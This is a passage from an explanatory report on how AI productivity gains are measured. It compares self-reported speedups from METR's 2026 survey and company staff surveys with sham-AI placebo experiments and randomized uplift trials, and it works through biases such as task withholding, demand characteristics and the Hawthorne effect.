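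### Speed and value in METR's 2026 survey

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers to three versions of the question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

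Both answers can be honest because they concern different things. The speed answer compares how long a set of tasks takes with and without AI. The value answer compares how much a person contributes in the same period with and without AI, including the effect of choosing different tasks. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. If it took her an hour instead of ten, she can correctly report a tenfold speedup on that task. But the dashboard mattered little to her project, so without AI she might never have spent ten hours building it.

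AI tends to raise reported speed more than value because it makes some low-value tasks so quick that people start doing them. AI can also add value that speed doesn't measure, by making it possible to do an important task that nobody could have done before. METR considers value closer to what matters for the pace of AI research, but harder for respondents to think about.

One METR survey question asked respondents how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. Another asked what fraction of that value they would have produced in the month without AI. Someone who answers two months to the first should answer one half to the second, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the two sets of answers. A third question asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have needed to hire. METR expected larger numbers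 for this question, because dividing work among several people is inefficient, but did not clearly find them.

METR warned in its report on the survey that the answers might be inaccurate, citing the 40-point overestimate in its own 2025 trial. It removed only 10 of 359 respondents for inconsistent or impossible answers, but consistent answers can still be wrong. The sample may also be unusual, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, while METR's staff and their acquaintances responded far more often.

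METR also looked more closely at the seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It found public results of two people's work and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described uses that seemed beyond what AI agents could do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected this had increased the quantity of output more than its value. The remaining two gave too little detail to judge.

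METR's employees reported smaller value gains than any other group in the survey. METR leans towards thinking that they lowered their estimates towards the truth because they knew about the 2025 trial. It also considered that they might have overreacted to that trial, or that their work might offer fewer chances to benefit from AI. If they reported smaller gains because they knew about the trial, then people's reports depend partly on what they have read about AI productivity, not just on what they have observed in their own work.

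The survey also asked about past and future value gains, using the same wording for each date. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 figure resembles the speed ratio of 1.32 that METR's trial participants had forecast at about that time, shortly before their logs showed a slowdown. The people and the quantities differ, so this resemblance does not prove the later answers wrong. A rising trend is also plausible, given how much the models improved.

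Correcting the reported threefold speedup for the error from 2025 gives a result that depends heavily on the method. Working three times as fast is a time change of −67%. Adding the 39 points by which the developers missed gives −28%, or a speed ratio of about 1.4. On the ratio scale, the developers had overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.25 / 0.84, or 1.49, and dividing by this factor gives a ratio of 2.0. If respondents instead erred like the Copilot participants, and the 35% meant time saved, the corrected ratio would be about 4.4. The survey alone cannot show which correction is right, or whether one is needed.

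METR still recommends surveys because they are cheap and AI companies can easily run them internally. It suggests asking about value instead of speed, and surveying managers or people who study productivity in the company. Managers may be less swayed by how pleasant the tool is to use, but like the users, they don't see the same work done without AI.

### What scientists and AI company staff report

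Academic scientists report speedups similar to those reported by METR's respondents. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), who all work for OpenAI or are paid by it, studied 1,819 scientists enrolled in an OpenAI plan for academic researchers. According to a Chinese news report on the study, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), the 251 scientists who answered a survey estimated that ChatGPT let them complete research tasks almost twice as fast. They thought coding for research would take nearly three times as long without AI, and developing ideas twice as long.

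These answers describe speed on particular tasks, not the value of a scientist's whole contribution. The respondents also chose to join a plan that gives them free AI tools, and some researchers commenting on the study pointed out that such people are already interested in AI. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubted the reported gains because people are poor judges of their own productivity, and he thinks AI enthusiasts are worse.

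About 45% of the surveyed scientists said that having to check or correct AI's answers limited its value. They evidently noticed that checking took time, as the developers in METR's trial did when they logged their time. The study's message data can't show whether the scientists subtracted enough of that time when they estimated their overall speed. The data show that scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example to have an answer checked or revised, but not how long the same work would have taken without AI.

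AI companies also ask their own staff about AI use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up AI research inside the company. Its process section covers researchers' views on using AI and measures of research activity, while its outputs section covers lines of code changed, research experiments and a capability index. This separation is sensible because researchers' opinions help explain how AI changes their work but do not measure what the work produced.

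Anthropic has cited staff surveys in its safety reports. In a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. The surveys Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and a later poll about its Mythos model had 130.

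How respondents interpret a question about speedup can matter as much as how accurately they answer it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines a fourfold estimate that Anthropic had described as consistent with its internal experience. Taken literally, the estimate would mean that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical employees worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The paper considers a gain that large very unlikely. Employees may have meant something narrower, such as how much longer their current tasks would take without AI. METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents understood the question this way, which would inflate the estimate because AI has already changed which tasks they do.

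Kwa's calculation from the growth in Anthropic's code doesn't rely on people's uncertain judgements of their own productivity, but it assumes that each line was as useful and concise as before, which is also uncertain.

According to Lorica, METR spent 11 weeks on its November assessment of Anthropic, examining employee surveys, staffing data, training compute and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's main estimate, that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, came from the models' benchmark results, not from employees' estimates of their own speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

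A doubling in a company's pace of progress neither confirms nor refutes a survey in which its staff say they work three times as fast, because faster individual work may not speed up the whole company equally. The surveys were only part of the evidence METR had seen at Anthropic, and METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Perceived and objective results across studies

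*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) compares perceived and objective findings on a larger scale. It reviews 45 studies of AI coding assistants and extracts 167 results from the 27 that explicitly examined productivity, classifying each result as positive, negative, neutral or mixed.

Of the 90 results based on developers' perceptions, 71.1% were positive and 6.7% negative. Of the 77 objective results, such as measured times or counts of code changes, 54.5% were positive and 14.3% negative. There was a larger gap between results where researchers only described a tendency, 81.5% of which were positive, and those where they tested the effect statistically, 53.9% of which were positive.

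Wittig and colleagues counted how many results pointed in each direction, not how large the effects were, and they mostly compared different studies with different tasks. The gap of about 17 percentage points between perceived and objective results therefore does not mean that people overestimate their speedup by 17%. Wittig and colleagues treated their statistical tests as exploratory because a study can contribute several results, which are not independent.

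The wording of questions may also explain part of the gap. Many surveys ask whether people agree that an AI tool improved their productivity, so someone who disagrees could mean that it had no effect or that it made them less productive. METR's exit survey avoided this problem by letting developers enter a number below 1 for a slowdown.

Enthusiasm for AI alone does not explain the pattern. When researchers asked developers to assess the tools themselves, five of eight results were negative, mostly because of inaccurate output. Developers often complained about AI's mistakes but still believed it made them more productive. METR's trial showed that someone can know an assistant makes mistakes, accurately log the time spent correcting them, and still overestimate how much time the assistant saves.

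## What belief in AI help does when there is no AI

The developers in METR's 2025 trial expected AI to help them and still thought afterwards that it had. The trial could not show how this belief affected their work, because the people who thought AI was helping were also using it. Researchers can isolate the effect of the belief by comparing people who believe they have AI help with people who don't, while giving AI to neither group.

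### How a sham-AI experiment works

In a sham-AI experiment, everyone does the same task unaided, but the researchers tell participants in one condition that an AI is helping them and in the other that it is not. Because the supposed AI does nothing, any difference between the conditions beyond chance comes from belief. If the outcome is log completion time, this difference is the term k_A − k_U in the error identity. The comparison cannot show whether confidence helped people in one condition or disappointment held them back in the other.

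Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, falsely told people that an AI was choosing puzzles of suitable difficulty for them. This deception works only if participants cannot inspect the AI's work, which rules out a sham research assistant.

These experiments measure people's expectations before the task, their subjective judgments afterwards (of their performance, the effort it took or the tool), and their objective performance (speed and accuracy). Belief in AI help can raise expectations without changing subjective judgments or objective performance.

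### Four cover stories

Kosch and colleagues had people unscramble words, with 45 seconds for each. They recruited 369 people for their first experiment and analysed 255; the main reason for exclusion was failing questions about the instructions. They told one group there would be no assistance, another that the system would adjust the difficulty to their errors, and a third that an AI would read their stress levels through a webcam. All three groups solved the same 20 puzzles. In the second experiment, with 100 recruits and 75 analysed, each person solved 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it.

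Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023), in *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, fitted 30 people with electrode caps and analysed data from 27. They told participants that an AI was reading their brain activity and playing an inaudible sound to sharpen their thinking. Participants then turned over cards that mostly won points but occasionally lost many, so the number of cards they turned measured how much risk they took. The researchers had rigged the game, so the experiment did not measure skill.

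In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023), 66 people, 64 of whom were included in the analysis, watched a letter flash on a screen for a twentieth of a second and pressed a key to show which of two letters it was. Each did 200 trials with a supposed AI adjusting the pace to their stress and 200 with it switched off. About half had read that the system improved performance and reduced stress, and the rest had read that it worsened performance, increased stress and was unreliable.

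von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, gave 28 students an ordinary office mouse. The students clicked on targets in three conditions: with no support, with an AI that supposedly corrected the cursor's path, and with an AI that supposedly responded to a sensor under their other hand. The researchers even staged a small setup error to make the software convincing. They chose the task because of Fitts' law, a well-tested rule that the time to reach a target rises with log₂(2D/W), where D is its distance and W its width. The rule lets researchers combine speed and accuracy into one measure, throughput, in bits per second.

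### Expectations rise, even after a warning

All four experiments raised participants' expectations. Participants in the mouse experiment predicted how they would do compared with the other conditions, from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). Their predictions averaged 3.6 for the plain mouse and 5.6 for each AI version. Villa and colleagues' participants expected to score 480 points with the augmentation and 347 without it.

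In Kosch and colleagues' first experiment, the error-based cover story raised participants' expectations, but the webcam cover story did not reliably do so. In the second, where each person experienced both conditions, participants expected to get 24.4 of 40 answers correct with the sham webcam AI and 21.1 without it. They got about 24 correct either way, so they predicted their score accurately with the sham AI and underestimated it without.

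Kloft and colleagues thought the negative description would lower people's expectations, but people still expected to do better with the AI. The comparison between descriptions is weaker than a randomized one because the researchers tested most of the negative group before starting on the positive group. They also ran an online replication, recruiting 95 people and analysing data from 90. Participants read the negative description and predicted their performance but did not do the letter task. They were again optimistic, and one reasoned that AI models enhance performance, so this one surely would too.

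The warning had some effect on people who had understood it. Half of the online participants had to answer questions about the description correctly before they could continue. This half expected to get about 3 more answers out of 200 right with the AI, which was indistinguishable from no improvement, while the other half expected about 20 more. Yet even those who had passed the check expected the AI to make them faster, although they knew it had reportedly made others worse. Telling participants in an uplift trial that the tool may not help is therefore unlikely to make their expectations neutral.

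### Judgments afterwards depend on the question

After the puzzles, people in Kosch and colleagues' second experiment still rated their performance as better with the AI. Their confidence had fallen by about the same amount in both conditions. Kloft and colleagues' participants also still believed that the AI helped them get more answers right, but their belief that it made them faster weakened from 62 to 55 on a scale where 50 meant no difference.

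Villa and colleagues also reported a lasting belief, but their evidence is weaker than it appears. They tested agreement on a seven-point scale against a neutral value of 3, although the midpoint is 4. Before the game, participants' agreement that they would do better with the augmentation averaged 4.8, which is clearly above 4. Afterwards it averaged 4.4, which is not reliably different from neutral with 27 people and a standard deviation of 1.7. The average for "made the task easier" was 3.7, which is slight disagreement.

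In the mouse experiment, ratings of workload and usability did not differ reliably between conditions. The mouse with the sensor had the lowest usability score, 73 out of 100, compared with 83 for the plain mouse. Yet in interviews, participants described the supposedly AI-corrected cursor as "smoother" and "faster", and nobody suspected deception.

Much of this inconsistency disappears when the questions are sorted by type. Participants rated their workload separately for each condition, and none of the four experiments found a reliable difference. The favourable judgments mostly came when researchers asked people to assess the AI's contribution or compare their performance with and without it. METR's exit survey also asked for such a comparison, and questions of this kind are the most likely to bring out existing beliefs.

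### Performance hardly changes

The table gives the objective results of the three experiments that measured performance.

| Experiment and measure | With sham AI | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, first experiment, error-based story: puzzles solved | 71.1% | 70.6% |
| Same experiment, webcam story: puzzles solved | 67.6% | 70.6% |
| Second experiment, webcam story: puzzles solved | 61.2% | 60.8% |
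| Kloft and colleagues: response time | 604 ms | 611 ms |
| Same experiment: correct answers | 90.07% | 89.35% |
| von Felten and colleagues, cursor-correcting story: throughput | 5.57 bits/s | 5.54 bits/s |
| Same experiment, sensor story: throughput | 5.60 bits/s | 5.54 bits/s |

Only Kloft and colleagues reported a reliable difference. Kosch and colleagues calculated that the data from their second experiment were 7.7 times as likely if the sham had no effect as under their alternative hypothesis. This favours no effect but does not rule out a modest one. Their test statistic implies a 95% interval of roughly −5 to +6 percentage points, and a 6-point gain would mean solving about a tenth more puzzles.

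Kosch and colleagues interpreted a correlation as partial support for an effect on performance. The more a person expected the AI to raise their score, the better they did in the AI condition relative to the condition without it (r = 0.28). But the researchers had assigned the descriptions, not how strongly each person believed them. Participants made a new prediction before each half of the experiment. Someone who got the AI condition second had already practised, so they could reasonably expect a higher score and also achieve one.

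The result on risk-taking has the same weakness. Telling people they were augmented did not change the average number of cards they turned over. People who expected to gain more from the augmentation took more risks when they thought it was on, but the researchers had not assigned those expectations either.

In *LLM-Generated Tips Rival Expert-Created Tips in Helping Students Answer Quantum-Computing Questions* (2024), students scored significantly higher when a label attributed a tip to a language model, regardless of who wrote it. The tips were real help, so the label may have changed how students used them. *Beyond expectations* (2026), which tested older adults online and did not involve AI, found that a positive suggestion changed people's expectations and perceptions but not their performance, while a negative suggestion did affect performance. If the same is true in uplift trials,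 a control group that expects to do badly without AI could distort the result more than an AI group that expects to do well.

### The drift-diffusion account

Participants in the letter task were slightly faster and slightly more accurate with the sham AI. People can answer faster by being less careful, but they usually make more mistakes. Kloft and colleagues used a drift-diffusion model to separate how well participants processed the letters from how careful they were.

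The model treats a choice as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts midway between two boundaries, one for each answer, and the person responds when it reaches one of them. Three parameters describe the process:

- The drift rate, ν, is the average speed at which evidence for the correct answer accumulates.
- The decision threshold, α, is the distance between the boundaries. A cautious person has a larger α and waits for more evidence.
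- The non-decision time, τ, covers everything else, such as seeing the letter and moving the finger.

With the noise scaled to one, the standard formulas are

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−αν))

mean response time = τ + (α / 2ν) · tanh(αν / 2).

A higher drift rate makes answers faster and more accurate. A higher threshold makes them more accurate but slower. A shorter non-decision time makes them faster without affecting accuracy.

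All three parameters changed when participants thought the AI was on. Converted from the model's log scale, the drift rate was about 6% higher, the threshold about 2% higher and the non-decision time about 4% shorter. Participants became slightly more cautious, although Kloft and colleagues had predicted that a positive description would make them less cautious. The researchers suggest that people who feel supported are more confident, which earlier research links to a higher drift rate, and are more ready to respond.

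However, the gain itself is uncertain. Seven milliseconds is a 1.1% reduction in time, whereas practice alone made people 23 ms faster between the first and second halves of the experiment. The paper reports the effect as 0.12 standard deviations of the within-person differences. For the 58 people in the performance analysis, an ordinary paired test would give a t statistic of 0.12 × √58, or about 0.9, when about 2 is usually needed for statistical significance. The paper's analysis gave a more certain result because it used more than 22,000 individual responses. It allowed people to differ in overall speed but not in how much the AI story affected them, which makes the result look more certain than a sample of 58 people can justify. The drift-diffusion model made the same assumption.

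The participants' reported beliefs also fit poorly with the explanation that belief in the AI caused the effect. After the debriefing, 10 of the 64 said they had not believed in the AI and 27 said they had been partly suspicious. The effect should have been weaker in those who did not believe, but it did not vary with what participants said, although they may have misremembered their beliefs once they knew the truth.

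The title of Aalto University's announcement of the experiment, *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, is stronger than these data support. In the announcement, Welsch, one of the study's authors, concludes that many studies of people using AI may have been skewed in AI's favour. That worry is reasonable for studies that ask users how much AI helped, but a 1% change in speed would hardly matter in a study that times them.

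### From letters and puzzles to research

If that 1% carried over in full to research, belief would save about 80 seconds on a two-hour task. METR's 2025 trial was far too imprecise to detect this. In the mouse experiment, throughput was at most about 1% higher with the sham, which points to an effect of similar size. But von Felten and colleagues planned their sample to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could not distinguish a gain this small from no gain.

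There are good reasons to doubt that the figure carries over to research work. A person who answers in 600 milliseconds has little freedom to work differently, but a researcher can persist with a problem, change methods or stop early. The sham experiments also lasted only about 15 to 70 minutes, while opinions of a tool can shift over weeks, as they did among the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Finally, a sham works in the background, so participants never decide when to use it or whether to trust its output. People using an AI research assistant make these decisions all day, and belief in its help can influence each one.

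The closest evidence comes from giving people real language models with false descriptions. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 online workers one of six models and a page that described it either accurately or as a stronger or weaker model. Some people who thought they had GPT-5 were using GPT-3.5. This resembles a balanced placebo design, which varies what people get independently of what they are told. Participants worked with the model to recreate an image, write a message to a recruiter and invent funny acronyms.

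As in the sham experiments, the description of the model changed people's opinions of it. Before using it, people who thought they had a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.5 out of 7, and those who thought they had a weaker one rated it at 4.8. A smaller gap remained after they used it. The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, not on the description.

The description also changed how people worked, at least on the acronym task. Those who thought they had a stronger model sent more and shorter messages, and their final answers were about twice as close to the model's wording. Those who thought they had a weaker one wrote longer messages and contributed more themselves. These differences were small or inconsistent on the other two tasks, so they may apply mainly to open-ended work. The experiment is also weak evidence about speed, because participants had to spend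 at least five minutes on each task and competed for a bonus based on quality.

In research, accepting more of an assistant's wording could save time on a routine script or let a serious error into an analysis. The quantum-computing experiment suggests that an AI label can have the opposite effect. The paper's proposed explanation is that students read the labelled tips more carefully because they knew that language models make mistakes. Belief in AI could therefore make a researcher faster or slower, depending on whether it leads them to rely on the output or check it, but the sham experiments gave participants nothing to rely on or check.

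## How knowing the assignment changes effort and the choice of tasks

In a trial of a real assistant, participants who know their assignment can rely on AI more than they normally would, or put more or less effort into unaided work. These reactions enter the error identity through k_A and k_U. Participants can also keep some tasks out of the trial. The trial may then measure the remaining tasks correctly but misstate how much time AI saves across all of a person's work.

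### Using AI because the study is about AI

METR told the developers in its 2025 trial to use AI as much or as little as they found helpful. Several still reported that being in the study sometimes led them to overuse it in unproductive ways. Such overuse lengthens the tasks done with AI and makes the tool look worse than it is in ordinary use, so it could have contributed to the slowdown the trial measured.

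To check whether overuse of AI explained the slowdown, Becker and colleagues asked the developers afterwards whether they had used AI as normal, experimented with it, or used it as much as possible. The slowdown was somewhat greater among those who said they had experimented or used AI as much as possible, but the paper reports no clear difference. Overuse is therefore unlikely to explain the whole slowdown. However, there were only 16 developers, and they classified their own use from memory, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

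Participants can also use AI too little. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, draws on interviews with people who run uplift trials. Many interviewees thought that participants with AI used it less than expected. Some had also seen overuse, for instance by people who forgot that they could also search the internet. Both mistakes make AI look less useful than it would be to skilled users. They bias the estimate only if people would not make them outside the trial.

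A control participant who secretly uses AI makes the two conditions more alike, which moves the measured effect towards zero. One specialist whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected more cheating in AI trials than in drug trials, where the control group usually has no way to get the drug. Becker and colleagues found three cases of AI use in 54 recordings of tasks where AI was prohibited, and at least one seemed accidental.

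Other participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and work harder when they have AI, which exaggerates how much time AI saves. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls this problem "demand characteristics", a term from psychology. It is hard to rule out in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a trial in which five people reproduced the computations of 20 research papers and worked faster with AI agents. All five were coauthors of the study. They published detailed logs of their sessions so that others could look for uneven effort, but it is difficult to tell from a log how hard someone tried to find a bug.

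### Discouragement and rivalry without AI

People who wanted a treatment and did not get it may lose motivation, a reaction known as resentful demoralization. Random assignment does not prevent it. *Virtual controls as an alternative to randomized controlled trials* gives the example of a study comparing a drug with psychotherapy, in which 80 of 100 volunteers would prefer the drug. Randomization balances preferences by putting about 40 of these 80 in each group, but 80% of the drug group then get the treatment they wanted, while 80% of the therapy group do not. Volunteers for an AI trial may well favour AI just as strongly, in which case most of the disappointed people would be in the control group.

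Control participants may instead work harder to prove that they can manage without the assistant. Researchers call this compensatory rivalry or the John Henry effect, after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill.

Suppose a job takes 100 minutes without AI and 80 with it, or 20% less time. If discouragement slows the people working without AI to 105 minutes, the measured reduction grows to 24%. If rivalry speeds them up to 95 minutes, it shrinks to 16%. A 5% change in their time shifts the result by about four percentage points.

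People in the same group can react to their assignment in opposite ways. In *Hope and despair*, an interview study within a rehabilitation trial, some control participants felt that they had lost out, while others were motivated to change by the assignment itself. The effects of these reactions could cancel out in the group's average. Everyone interviewed in the treatment group said they would have been disappointed to be assigned to the control group, and four thought they might have left the trial.

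Some people leave a trial when they learn their assignment. *And Then He Got into the Wrong Group* reports case managers' recollections of telling participants in another trial that they would exercise by themselves with an elastic band instead of joining a training programme. One person quit on the spot, and another slammed the door. Some managers found that people took the news well once they understood why the study needed both groups. Because the managers were recalling memorable cases, their accounts cannot show how common each reaction was.

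The direction of the bias from dropout depends on who leaves. If the people who find the tasks hardest leave the control group, the apparent effect of AI would probably shrink, because the remaining control participants would be more skilled and the AI group would have less of an advantage over them. *Principles and Guidelines* describes this case but concludes that it inflates the effect. Dropout would inflate the effect if the most skilled people left the control group, perhaps because they had better uses for their time.

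Uplift trials provide little direct evidence on effort. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, both groups reported similar effort, which counts against a large reaction in either direction. Discouragement could more easily have slowed work in METR's trial, which paid developers by the hour, so they lost no money by working slowly on tasks without AI. But the developers wanted the tasks done, and none of them had to go without AI for the whole study.

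### What remains of the Hawthorne effect

Participants may also behave differently because researchers are studying them. This is the Hawthorne effect, named after a telephone equipment factory near Chicago where engineers varied the lighting between 1924 and 1927. According to the textbook story, the workers' output rose after every change, even when the light got dimmer.

Nobody had formally analysed the Hawthorne lighting data, and scholars believed they had been destroyed. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, traced the data to archives in Milwaukee and Boston and found that the usual account of the experiment was wrong. The engineers had made every lighting change on a Sunday. Output rose the next day, but it rose just as much on Mondays when the lighting had stayed the same.

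The original experiment contains at most weak hints of an effect. Levitt and List found that output was 3–4% higher while experiments were under way than before they began. This difference disappeared when they compared days within the same room and month, so something else may have been raising output over the longer run. The workers also responded slightly more to artificial light, which the engineers controlled, than to daylight.

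Later research has not shown the Hawthorne effect to be a single effect with a typical size either. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) collected 19 studies designed to measure it, nearly all in health research. Twelve found statistically significant evidence that taking part in research changed behaviour. Pooling the 14 studies with yes-or-no outcomes gave an odds ratio of 1.17 (95% interval 1.06 to 1.30), where 1 means no effect. The five randomized trials among them gave 1.06 (0.98 to 1.14). McCambridge and colleagues advised caution about any pooled figure because the studies differed so much in what they did to participants.

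In an uplift trial, researchers watch people in both conditions. If being watched cuts everyone's time by 4%, the 100 and 80 minutes in the example above become 96 and 76.8, and the time change is still −20%. Being watched biases the result only if it affects the two conditions differently. It could do so by reducing idle time, which took up a somewhat larger share of the work when METR's developers could use AI. One developer said he spent time on Twitter while waiting for AI to generate code. If a screen recorder discourages this, it will shorten the AI tasks more than the others and exaggerate the time AI saves.

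### The order and scope of tasks

The developers in METR's 2025 trial received their assignments in batches and chose which task to do first. If they had done the unaided tasks while fresh and left the AI tasks for later, the AI tasks would have taken longer for reasons unrelated to AI. No developer reported doing this, but the researchers could not see the developers' whole working day and did not rule it out.

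The developers also had some freedom over how much to do. They described each task before the coin flip, but a description such as "fix this bug" does not specify how many tests to write or how much nearby code to tidy up. If AI makes such extras easy, developers may add them. The AI tasks then take longer, and the trial understates the time AI saves on the original task.

One developer said AI had led to more work on a project's Python tooling than would otherwise have seemed worthwhile. When AI was allowed, developers wrote 47% more code per hour they had expected the task to take without AI. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16), and longer code does not always do more. Growth in the scope of tasks probably did not cause the slowdown, because developers who noticed their own tasks growing were slowed less than the rest.

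Changes in scope bias the result in the other direction when researchers start from the finished work and ask how long it would have taken without AI. Epoch AI treats its own estimates of the time saved on engineers' code as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or something different.

For example, suppose a feature takes 100 minutes unaided and 80 with AI, and the developer with AI spends 10 more minutes on tests that would have taken 40 by hand. A trial that times the task would measure 90 minutes with AI against 100 without, a 10% reduction. The feature and tests together would have taken 140 minutes unaided, so the reduction for the same work is 36%. For the original feature alone, it is 20%.

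### Unfinished tasks in the early-2025 trial

Participants who finish only some of their tasks can also undo the balance that randomization creates. If they abandon hard tasks when they can't use AI, the unaided tasks they finish are easier, and AI appears to save less time.

Becker and colleagues found little sign that knowing the assignment affected which tasks developers completed. Three developers left a total of seven unaided tasks unfinished, and four left a total of six AI tasks unfinished. Among developers who finished everything, the slowdown was 21%, close to the main result. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because the tasks proved too hard. They said the assignment had not influenced these decisions, and the researchers reached the same conclusion after reviewing the tasks.

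### METR's second trial

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reported data from 57 developers, who had a median of ten years' experience, on more than 800 tasks in 143 software repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR kept the basic design of the first trial but paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150.

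| Developers | Time change | 95% interval | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| New (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Neither result rules out a slowdown, and the two groups do not differ reliably. The returning developers' change from the first trial's +19% is harder to attribute to chance, since it is about 2.3 standard errors if the two estimates are treated as independent. But only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and the tasks that people were willing to submit had also changed.

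By this time, many developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out longer tasks by themselves. More developers declined to join the trial because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they were not submitting some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

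Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI for it, and one finished none of these tasks. This matters most when the tasks AI helps with are also long. Suppose 70 of a developer's tasks take 100 minutes unaided and 95 with AI, and the other 30 take 200 minutes unaided and 80 with AI. If the coin flip splits each kind evenly and the developer finishes everything, the average time is 30% lower with AI. If the developer abandons ten of the 15 long tasks assigned to the no-AI condition, the measured reduction is 20%. Adjusting for each task's expected duration does not remove this bias, because few long unaided tasks remain and so the comparison gives long tasks less weight.

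Agents also made working time harder to log, because developers often switched to an unrelated task while an agent ran. Logging the whole wait under the first task counts those minutes twice and makes AI look slower than it is. If developers leave the wait out, they may also forget to log the time they spent checking on the agent, which can make AI look faster than it is.

### How withheld tasks shrink the saving

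A simpler example, in which every task that enters the trial is finished, shows the effect of withholding tasks. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, 70 of them would take 95 minutes each and the other 30 would take 40. The developer dreads doing those 30 by hand and may not submit them all. A trial times each task in only one condition, so the table gives the average result over many random assignments.

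| Tasks submitted | Total time without AI | Total time with AI | Time change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 10,000 min | 7,850 min | −21.5% |
| 80 (20 of the 30 withheld) | 8,000 min | 7,050 min | −12% |
| 70 (all 30 withheld) | 7,000 min | 6,650 min | −5% |

Withholding a fifth of the tasks removes almost half of the measured saving. Randomization cannot correct this because it balances only the tasks entered into the trial, and a larger trial would make the estimate more precise but leave the same bias. Averaging logarithms, as METR does, gives more weight to large proportional savings, but the result shrinks similarly, from −27% to −15%.

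It has the same effect if the developers who gain most from AI refuse to take part, because the average then covers only those who gain less.

### A likely lower bound and weak evidence

METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound on how much AI sped these developers up, because both kinds of selection removed cases where people expected AI to help most. The true saving could be smaller than the estimate, either by chance or because other biases outweighed the selection. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Someone who feels that way may do unaided tasks grudgingly and slowly, which would exaggerate the saving.

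The bound also depends on developers knowing where AI helps. They withheld tasks based on how much they expected AI to help, and METR's first trial showed that such expectations can be far too optimistic. Withholding makes the measured saving too small only if AI would have saved a larger share of the time on the withheld tasks than on the submitted ones.

METR calls the data only very weak evidence about how much the speedup has grown since early 2025, because nobody knows how much time AI would have saved on the missing tasks or for the missing developers. It thinks the selection affected a minority of tasks and developers, which limits the bias. The pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour makes the two trials harder to compare, because the lower rate is easier to turn down. METR believes that higher expectations of AI did more than the lower pay to discourage people from taking part, but both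 changed at once, so the trial cannot separate their effects. METR is considering other designs, including shorter and more intensive experiments.

An outside reanalysis of the public data gives a rough idea of how much selection might matter. It estimated that AI reduced task time by about 6% overall, by 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The largest estimated reduction for any one developer was 25%. If half of all tasks and half of all developers were missing from the data, and the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains, the estimated overall reduction would be 20%.

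That figure is an illustration, not a correction. The one-hour cut-off was chosen partly because it produced a large difference between tasks, and the reanalysis did not estimate its uncertainty. Half is probably too high an estimate of the share of tasks missing, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld any tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. On the other hand, the data include only tasks that developers were willing to risk doing by hand. A task that AI cuts from 20 hours to two has a time change of −90%. If developers withheld most such tasks, the submitted tasks provide little information about them.

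Some of the withheld tasks may also be worth less than the time AI saves on them. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) calls work that someone takes on only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". In a more extreme version of METR's example of documents and pull requests, AI cuts the time a pull request takes from five hours to one. With AI, the engineer does her old mix of work 1.67 times as fast and her new mix 3 times as fast, while the value of her work rises by a factor of 2.24 under METR's assumptions.

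When developers submit only tasks they would be willing to do by hand, the trial's task list looks less like the work they do with AI and more like the work they did before it. The trial then misses some of the time AI saves them, but it may miss less of the value AI adds.

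## Learning the tool and the fading of novelty

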